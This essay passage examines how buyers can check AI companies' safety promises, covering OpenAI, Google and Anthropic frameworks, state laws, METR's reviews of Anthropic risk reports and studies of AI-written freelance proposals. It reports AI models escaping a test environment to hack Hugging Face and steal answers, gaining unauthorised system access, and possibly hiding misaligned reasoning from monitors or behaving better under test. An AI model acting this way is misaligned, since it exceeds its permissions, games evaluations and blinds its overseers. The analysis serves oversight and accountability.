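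The Midas Project charged that the safeguards against deception and sabotage were missing. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in testing. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the system card.

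Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before releasing the model. OpenAI conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The safeguards therefore depended on a condition that OpenAI could not measure well, and OpenAI alone decided whether the model met it.

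Outsiders can't settle whether this reinterpretation is fair without knowing what the drafters meant. Buyers can protect themselves by assuming that a company will read any ambiguous sentence in its own favour. A buyer who did this in January 2026 would have expected that OpenAI might skip the safeguards.

Google faced a similar charge the same month. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had "conducted additional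 safety evaluations". A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, from which Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Even if Gallagher is right, Google may have kept its promise, because it promised to evaluate the model and says that it did, although the public couldn't see the results.

### The promise to halt

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Under OpenAI's framework, when a model reaches "Critical", the highest risk level, the company will "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards good enough for that level.

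Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, and Calvin both thought the models had probably reached Critical. But Johnston admitted that the threshold's wording leaves room for dispute. A model can reach the threshold by finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The Hugging Face attack looks closer to that description, though OpenAI could dispute whether the strategy was new or the target well defended.

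OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It promised to publish a technical report once it had reviewed the incident, and it kept that promise by publishing a report on 26 August. The promise left little room for argument about whether OpenAI had kept it.

The pledge to halt is much harder to check. Read literally, it lets OpenAI resume work once it has written down the necessary standards, even if it hasn't yet built the safeguards. OpenAI had released its new Astra models by mid-September, but an outsider can't tell whether it had decided that no model was Critical or that it had already done enough to resume. The Midas Project then also accused OpenAI of not publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

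### Rewriting the promise to pause

Anthropic avoided this kind of dispute by changing its written commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to consist of "if-then" commitments. If a model had a given dangerous capability, Anthropic would have to provide a given safeguard, and would pause if it could not. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model was dangerous could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

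Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight, because a strict promise can corrupt the tests that trigger it, and a company that drops the promise may measure its models more honestly. Companies also argue that they should update their policies as they learn more about the risks. A safeguard that seemed essential in 2023 may turn out to be useless, and holding a company to it would waste effort. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that technologists should lead because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

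Critics reply that the companies are responding more to competition than to new knowledge. Kaplan's reason supports them because it concerns what other companies are doing, not how dangerous the models are. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, most of whom were already worried about advanced AI, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". OpenAI's framework still contained the "halt" sentence that month, so OpenAI had at most weakened its commitment. Meta had said in its earlier framework that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

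METR found that eight of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting development and that all twelve provided for updates, so a company could remove its halting conditions through an update. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Readers could tell from the wording that Anthropic was free to drop its commitment to pause, but they needed to consider its incentives to predict that it would do so.

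### Did better frameworks hold up better?

The evidence is too thin to say whether companies with better frameworks follow them more closely. xAI's record fits that idea. Among the five companies that all three scorecards cover, it had the lowest framework score from Stelling and colleagues and has the clearest apparent breach. But Anthropic had the highest score and dropped its most demanding promise, and OpenAI, which scored one point lower, has repeatedly been accused of ignoring its own rules.

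Detailed frameworks also give watchdogs more specific promises to check. The Midas Project could accuse xAI of exceeding its 50% limit only because xAI had published one. A company that had promised to "consider honesty as appropriate" could have released the same model without facing that accusation. A fair comparison would require checking every promise that has come due, including those nobody complained about.

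### What the law now adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, and bans misleading statements about compliance. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify what they say. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

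SB 53 punishes a company for breaching its safety plan but lets it revise the plan, provided that it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Courts would have to decide whether a reinterpretation like OpenAI's counts as a violation. Johnston called the alleged GPT-5.3-Codex violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company adopt almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

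Companies can also choose which of their promises the law covers. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary, and says its risk tiers have no binding safeguards attached. A buyer who sees a high score for an AI company's framework should ask whether the scorers read the document that the state can enforce.

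Gallagher notes that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.0001% of that. A company that expected to lose weeks of sales by delaying a model would save money by releasing it on time and paying the fine.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following its Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to define "measurable" tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This should leave less room for disputes like the one over "Critical", though a company could still argue about the measurements. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that could far exceed SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

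### Enforcement so far

Nobody appears to have announced a fine under SB 53. When the Midas Project made its charge in February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the later Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, now says that settling for a narrower bill was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

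California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these allegations yet. OpenAI has said it is isolating its test environments more fully and adding monitoring.

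The suit includes rare figures on the gap between what an AI company disclosed and what happened. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A buyer who relied on the public record would have known of about a third of these incidents at most. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about the full set. If that is true, even a regulator with subpoenas can struggle to learn what a company does in practice.

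California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, as well as court orders and the surrender of profits. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000 across both defendants. It could also count each misleading statement or each person misled, which might produce a much larger sum.

European enforcement is at an earlier stage. The European Commission gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The requests cover safety, security and copyright.

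### What outside auditors could add

Gallagher says most proposals for fixing this system focus on independent auditing, and agrees that companies shouldn't judge their own compliance. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is beginning to develop ways for outsiders to judge that compliance.

But an audit that checks a company against its own promises can be only as strict as those promises. Gallagher warns that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably say yes, because Anthropic designed that document to be easy to pass. In US financial auditing, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so companies don't set the rules they are audited against. As long as AI companies write their own rules, auditors may be able to detect breaches, but a company could avoid a breach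 by revising its promises first.

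## Anthropic's risk reports, read with and without internal evidence

Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has read several of them alongside unpublished material. A buyer can compare METR's conclusions with what the published text suggests to see roughly how much a careful outside reader would miss.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of these reports, put the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has since published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and two broader ones, in February and August 2026. The table lists five of METR's reviews.

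| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | What METR saw that the public did not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, test data, written answers, interviews |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions |
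| May 2026 | Risk from models automating research is very low | Further internal material, some of it from an earlier review |
| October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models is low | The unredacted report only |
| November 2026 | Risk from models automating research is low | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |

METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating all five times, but it often found the reasons for the rating weaker than Anthropic did.

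### October 2025: a wrong answer on a checklist

The pilot report gave three main reasons for its rating: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed almost ten weeks of questions and revisions.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the argument depended on. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it, and anyone monitoring the reasoning would then miss the cheating.

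Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic found the contrary evidence itself and passed it on, but a public reader could not have caught the mistake.

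The correction did not change METR's overall verdict. METR was slightly less confident because it thought the model might have learned to keep misaligned reasoning out of its chain of thought. But METR considered this unlikely, and thought Opus 4 was too limited to do much damage anyway.

Some of METR's other objections did not require special access. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the auditors found the problem. METR replied that the misbehaviour was so broad, common and surprising that it was not hard to catch. Success on those models was therefore little evidence that Anthropic would catch something rare or subtle.

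METR judged that only two of the redactions in the public report affected its assessment. One hid an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than it had used for an earlier model. The other hid details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR used the redacted material to agree that the conclusion also held for Opus 4.1, so the public had to take METR's word on that model. METR relied on Anthropic for the computing estimates because it could not verify them directly.

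It also tried to check Anthropic's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies, which gives the answers some support, but the interview would not have exposed a mistake that the whole company shared.

METR's review process improved the report. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Readers of the published report therefore saw Anthropic's reasoning after METR had helped to fix it, and would probably have overestimated how good it was originally.

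### March and May 2026: agreeing for other reasons

METR next reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main worry was that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better than usual. METR also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it thought several of the supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments.

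By then METR had Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It still wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Any buyer could have known about that public record, and it is modest evidence because successful sabotage might not show up as an incident for a long time, if at all.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the automated-research part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff about how they used the model.

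METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The wider argument dealt with full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before then.

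A careful member of the public could have spotted that last gap, but finding the miscounted answer probably required seeing the survey responses. Despite these problems, Anthropic would have earned the point on a scorecard that recorded only whether a company surveys its staff.

METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because its own tests had since suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Extra evidence did change METR's verdict this time, but METR cited its own tests and the public record, not Anthropic's confidential files.

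Anthropic planned to revise both reports in response to the reviews, so METR published two versions of each review, including an updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and advised readers to use the original. That is sensible advice for a buyer, because the original review shows how well Anthropic reasoned without help, before its response to criticism affected the result.

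### October 2026: the examples Anthropic left out

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the 186-page August 2026 report covers threats from misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted the rating to reflect its uncertainty.

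Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. The appendix describes tests of the monitoring and lists its limitations. Few companies publish this much, and most scorers would give credit for it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the unredacted report and had less access than METR had been given a year earlier.

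Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A buyer who saw only the word "low" would have missed how quickly that rating could become outdated. An argument based on what models can't do gets weaker as they improve. When Anthropic published the report, it already had an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the other main model the section covered.

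Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published these criticisms and accepted them as fair. A model assessing its maker's claims about models like itself is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer. Still, Mythos 5 and METR both had access to withheld material, and both found the public version too reassuring in places.

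METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different redactions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR told readers whether important evidence was missing from its own text. In October, Anthropic had cut the missing examples from its own report but made no redactions to the review. A buyer who read "no redactions" at the top of that review could easily have assumed that the public had seen all the important evidence.

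METR had much greater access for its next two publications, in November. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had updated in the August report.

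Readers could check much less of the reasoning this time. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The subject was unusually sensitive commercially, so the redactions may not be typical. But they show that giving a reviewer more access doesn't necessarily give the public more to check.

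### The filters that were not running

None of these five reviews covered biological weapons, the subject of the most concrete failure disclosed in the August report. In May 2025, Anthropic announced filters to stop its most capable models from helping anyone build such a weapon. But until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test its models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

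About 50,000 people had access to these platforms during the eleven months, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. They produced around 133 million exchanges, roughly 2,700 per person. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with checks too weak to keep out someone intent on misuse.

The fault also stopped the logging that normally sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer, so Anthropic received no alerts from these conversations. It would also have received none if the filters had been working and nobody had tried to misuse the models. The lack of alerts therefore looked like a sign that nothing was wrong.

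In October 2025, about five months into the gap, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that its claims to have found none would be more convincing. METR was writing about sabotage, but the advice would have applied equally well here.

Anthropic later had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Anthropic's staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clear case of worrying misuse, though a few conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were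 short.

This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, but weaker evidence about the 378 from red-teaming. If 36 of those (9.5%) had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the sample can't confidently rule out that many. The true number is probably much lower. But red-teamers are paid to ask harmful questions, so real misuse would be hard to recognise among their transcripts. The completeness of the search also depended on how many harmful conversations Claude failed to flag.

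Anthropic had published its February report while the gap was still open. It now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has corrected the February rating for this risk from very low to low. It also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

It is hard to say how much the change of rating should matter to a buyer, because METR used both "very low" and "low" for the same conclusion in its October 2025 review. It is more useful to know that a major safeguard had been missing from a large platform for most of a year, and that the company's own risk assessment had overlooked it.

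### When the writer does not know

The February report was probably sincere. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and raised a risk rating it had already published, which a company trying to hide the problem would have had little reason to do. The report was also detailed. It was wrong because Anthropic had not thought to look at the contractor platforms, and readers could not have discovered that from the wording, however closely they read it.

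Theories of cheap talk and costly signals offer little help with this kind of error. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally knows whether her ability is high, and the employer only has to work out whether she is telling the truth. Anthropic was more like a Sally who is mistaken about her ability. A fine for lying would not have changed what this Sally said, but a fine for being wrong might have made her check first. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft also had unnoticed gaps, with fatal consequences.

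Anthropic had a similar surprise with its cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

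The fourth incident and the mistake on the 2025 checklist came to light in much the same way. Anthropic had to produce evidence for someone outside the company, and that was enough to expose each error without METR having to find it. Buyers can use this even if they lack the skill to judge the evidence. For example, a buyer could ask a vendor to list every route by which people reach its model and show when someone last confirmed that the filters were working on each one. A vendor that has never made such a list might discover a gap while writing it.

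Disclosures like Anthropic's can also mislead a buyer who compares vendors. The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A competitor that had the same gap but had never looked for it would therefore appear safer than Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report disclosed alarming things Anthropic did not have to reveal, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Buyers who simply count admitted failures give vendors a reason to stop looking for failures or disclosing them.

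### A reviewer that needs permission

METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it, and Anthropic has had some control over what METR publishes. In October 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It had also reviewed the October 2025 text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says it didn't change its conclusions either time.

Anthropic had a more direct role in METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Much of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR disclosed all of this, so a buyer can take it into account, but the evaluation was much less independent than an inspection would be.

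That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its supervisors away and Anthropic can. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, accepts valuable free access to AI models from the companies it evaluates, and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at those companies.

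The objection that Anthropic has the power to end the arrangement is hard to answer, since it would hold however honest METR's staff were. The suggestion that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it fits the record less well. METR publicly found one section of a risk report inadequate and another far from adequate to rule out misalignment. But it never rejected an overall rating in these five reviews, and each time it seems to have believed that the risk was low or very low. Nobody yet knows what METR would write if it thought the risk was high, or whether Anthropic would let it publish.

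METR was reviewing sabotage and automated research, so even a reviewer with legal powers and no ties to Anthropic could have done the same job perfectly without looking at the contractor platforms, where the filters were missing. Someone would also have had to ask for a review of the biological safeguards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the gap in August.

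## Freelance proposals before and after AI writing tools

Buyers can seldom find out whether an AI company's safety claims are true. On Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for small online jobs, buyers usually learn within weeks whether a written offer led to good work. The site kept records of the offers and the results, and in April 2023 it added an AI tool that writes offers. Researchers could therefore study how well buyers judged offers and what changed once anyone could produce a good one in seconds.

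Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Freelancers sent a price and a short written proposal, and the employer could hire one of them or nobody. The average job received 29 proposals before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 63 afterwards.

### Scoring the proposals

Galdin and Silbert used a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to its job. They gave the model each proposal with its job post, and it scored the proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer understood the goal of the job and had a plan for it. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone, which a freelancer could reuse in any proposal.

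The tailoring marks counted double, but they dropped to zero if the freelancer had sent a nearly identical proposal for another job. The final score ranged from 0 to 18.

In a small test, the model's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other. The scoring was therefore about as reliable as human scoring, but the test didn't show whether a high score meant anything. To check that, the researchers estimated effort from click data, as the time between a freelancer first opening the job post and submitting a proposal. They also looked at whether the freelancer who won the job completed it with a five-star rating. The rating is the employer's opinion, so a program with a hidden security flaw could still get five stars.

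One employer, for example, wanted an online shop where customers could design their own blankets. A freelancer who spent 33 seconds on a proposal promised to build what the employer needed and listed some programming skills. The proposal scored 6.0. Another freelancer, who spent just over two minutes, mentioned letting customers choose colours and upload photos, and asked whether the shop would need a private app. This proposal scored 14.8, despite its shaky English.

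### What tailoring told employers

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) improved a freelancer's chance of winning the job as much as bidding $26 less. Employers were willing to pay for tailoring, but they placed no statistically significant value on the four qualities that a freelancer could paste into every proposal.

Employers seem to have judged these proposals well. Among 8,185 freelancers who won jobs, those whose proposals scored 3 points higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Accounting for effort removed about two-fifths of this link, which suggests that tailoring was informative partly because it took time. Individual freelancers also wrote better-tailored proposals when they spent longer on them. Tailoring therefore worked much like the costly signals in Spence's theory, even though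 the average freelancer spent only about a minute and a half on a proposal.

These results cover only freelancers who won jobs. An employer who hired someone with a poor proposal may have had another good reason to hire them. If so, the true link between tailoring and good work was probably stronger than estimated.

### After the writing tools arrived

Freelancer.com's tool writes a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile at the click of a button. Its proposals scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the earlier average for all proposals. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when the tool had been available for nearly a year.

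| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in price that helps as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star finish with 3 more points | 5 percentage points | None |
| Extra chance of a five-star finish with twice the effort | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

(The last row compares freelancers with similar scores, prices and reputations.) Freelancers who put in more effort still did better work, but employers could no longer judge that effort from the writing. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. For a car-finance website, one freelancer spent 31 seconds on a proposal using the tool, and it scored 14.8, while another spent over two minutes writing one without it, and it scored 10.9.

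The later figures on five-star work come from only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Although proposal scores varied more than before, the differences no longer helped employers pick out the freelancers who would do good work.

Employers noticed the change, but they don't seem to have adjusted fully. They still valued one standard deviation more tailoring at about $15, although it no longer predicted a five-star result. Some may have valued something the ratings miss, such as how pleasant a freelancer is to deal with.

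### A simulated market without signals

Galdin and Silbert could not observe freelancers' ability directly, so they built a model to estimate it. In the model, each freelancer chooses a price and an amount of effort, weighing the chance of winning the job against the burden of the effort, which is lighter for more able freelancers. The researchers used each freelancer's actual price and effort to work out what level of ability would make those choices sensible.

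The estimated correlation between a proposal's score and the freelancer's ability was 0.55. This is partly a result of the model's design, because the model estimates ability from effort, and effort also raises the score. The five-star ratings are a better test of whether the proposals were informative because they reflect what happened after the hire.

The researchers then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals and choose by price and visible facts such as reputation and country. In this market, employers hire freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The visible facts don't help much because they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able freelancers also tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when employers choose mainly on price.

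This shift is a model's estimate, based on data from before ChatGPT, of what would happen if writing took no effort and nothing else changed. Nobody has observed it in the real market. Real employers can also exchange private messages with freelancers before hiring, which the simulation leaves out.

Employers in the simulation end up slightly better off because the average winning bid falls by 5%, which more than offsets the weaker work. A lower price compensates less well for an unsafe product, because the people it harms may not be the ones who saved money.

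### Word overlap, callbacks and past reviews

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same tool using a simpler measure of tailoring. For 5.5 million proposals for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from January to September 2023, they calculated how much each proposal's words overlapped with those in the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. This takes little computing power at scale, but proposals that copy sentences from the job post score higher, and "developer" and "programmer" count as unrelated words.

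Only freelancers on certain membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared changes in their proposals with changes in everyone else's. Using the tool raised overlap by 1.36 standard deviations. The weakest writers improved most, and the best gained about 27% less.

The tool also seemed to bring more callbacks, meaning private messages from employers who wanted to talk. Using it raised the callback rate by an estimated 3.6 percentage points from a normal rate of 7%. This evidence is much weaker, because the researchers report that the result was significant only at the 10% level and that the gain faded after two months. The abstract of their November 2026 version no longer mentions it. They also didn't test whether the weak writers, who gained most in overlap, gained most in callbacks.

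The clearer result is that overlap became less informative. The link between overlap and callbacks fell by 51% after the launch, or 52% in the newer version, even though freelancers used the tool for only about 17% of proposals. The estimate changed little when the researchers allowed for the release of GPT-4 a month before the launch.

A minority of users could have such a large effect because employers couldn't tell which proposals came from the tool. In Cui and colleagues' model, an employer who sees a proposal of quality h marks it down by

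A × g(h)

where A is how much the tool adds to quality and g(h) is the chance that the writer of such a proposal had the tool. Suppose the tool adds 2 points and 40% of proposals at a given level come from people who have it. The employer takes 0.8 points off all of them. That is too little for the people with the tool and unfair to everyone who did the work by hand.

When deciding whom to call back, employers relied slightly more on past reviews, which the tool couldn't change. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's review-based rank on the site grew by about 5%. This increase was small compared with the fall in the value of overlap, and the researchers found no such increase for hiring decisions. Still, any shift towards past reviews makes it harder for good newcomers to get started. The share of jobs that employers filled and the share that freelancers completed did not noticeably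 change.

In the November 2026 version, Cui and colleagues add that the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened immediately, and more so for experienced employers. This suggests that hiring experience helps buyers notice when a signal has lost its value.

### Recruiters in the Netherlands

An experiment at two Dutch universities found no clear evidence that using AI to write cover letters led to more interviews. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Some students could use ChatGPT 3.5, the most advanced free version in spring 2024, and the others could not. Two recruiters from the relevant company marked each letter without knowing about the two groups.

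Letters from the ChatGPT group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, but recruiters were not significantly more likely to say they would interview the writers. The researchers say this is because ChatGPT helped most with introductions and closings, while recruiters' decisions depended more on the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity. There was no definite improvement in clarity because the letters had fewer mistakes but longer words.

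That explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The estimated gain was 0.15 standard deviations for the motivation section and 0.25 for the introduction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could also have missed a moderate increase in interviews.

The Dutch result may not conflict with the Freelancer.com result. The gain in callbacks on Freelancer.com was uncertain and short-lived, and it came in the first weeks after the tool's launch, before employers had time to adapt. By spring 2024, recruiters knew that many applicants used AI.

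The two sets of readers also wanted different things. Employers on Freelancer.com wanted signs that the freelancer had read and understood the job post, which the AI tool had access to. Recruiters wanted to know why the student wanted that job, and ChatGPT didn't have this information unless the student provided it. Newer models may be better at getting applicants to explain their reasons.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed letters from the first one to 401 recruiters. One group had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT and was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The recruiters who felt most confident were no more accurate than the rest. The researchers told another group which letters involved ChatGPT, and that group rated the best human-written letters more highly than the guessing group did. However, only two letters were both human-written and in the top third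 for quality, so this finding needs a larger test.

The researchers also had ChatGPT mark the letters from the first experiment. It consistently gave higher marks to the letters it had helped to write, though it wasn't told which those were. A buyer who uses AI to score written claims might therefore favour vendors who used AI to write them.

Both experiments show how recruiters react to AI-assisted letters, but not whether the recruiters picked the right people, because neither followed the students into a job.

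### What carries over to safety claims

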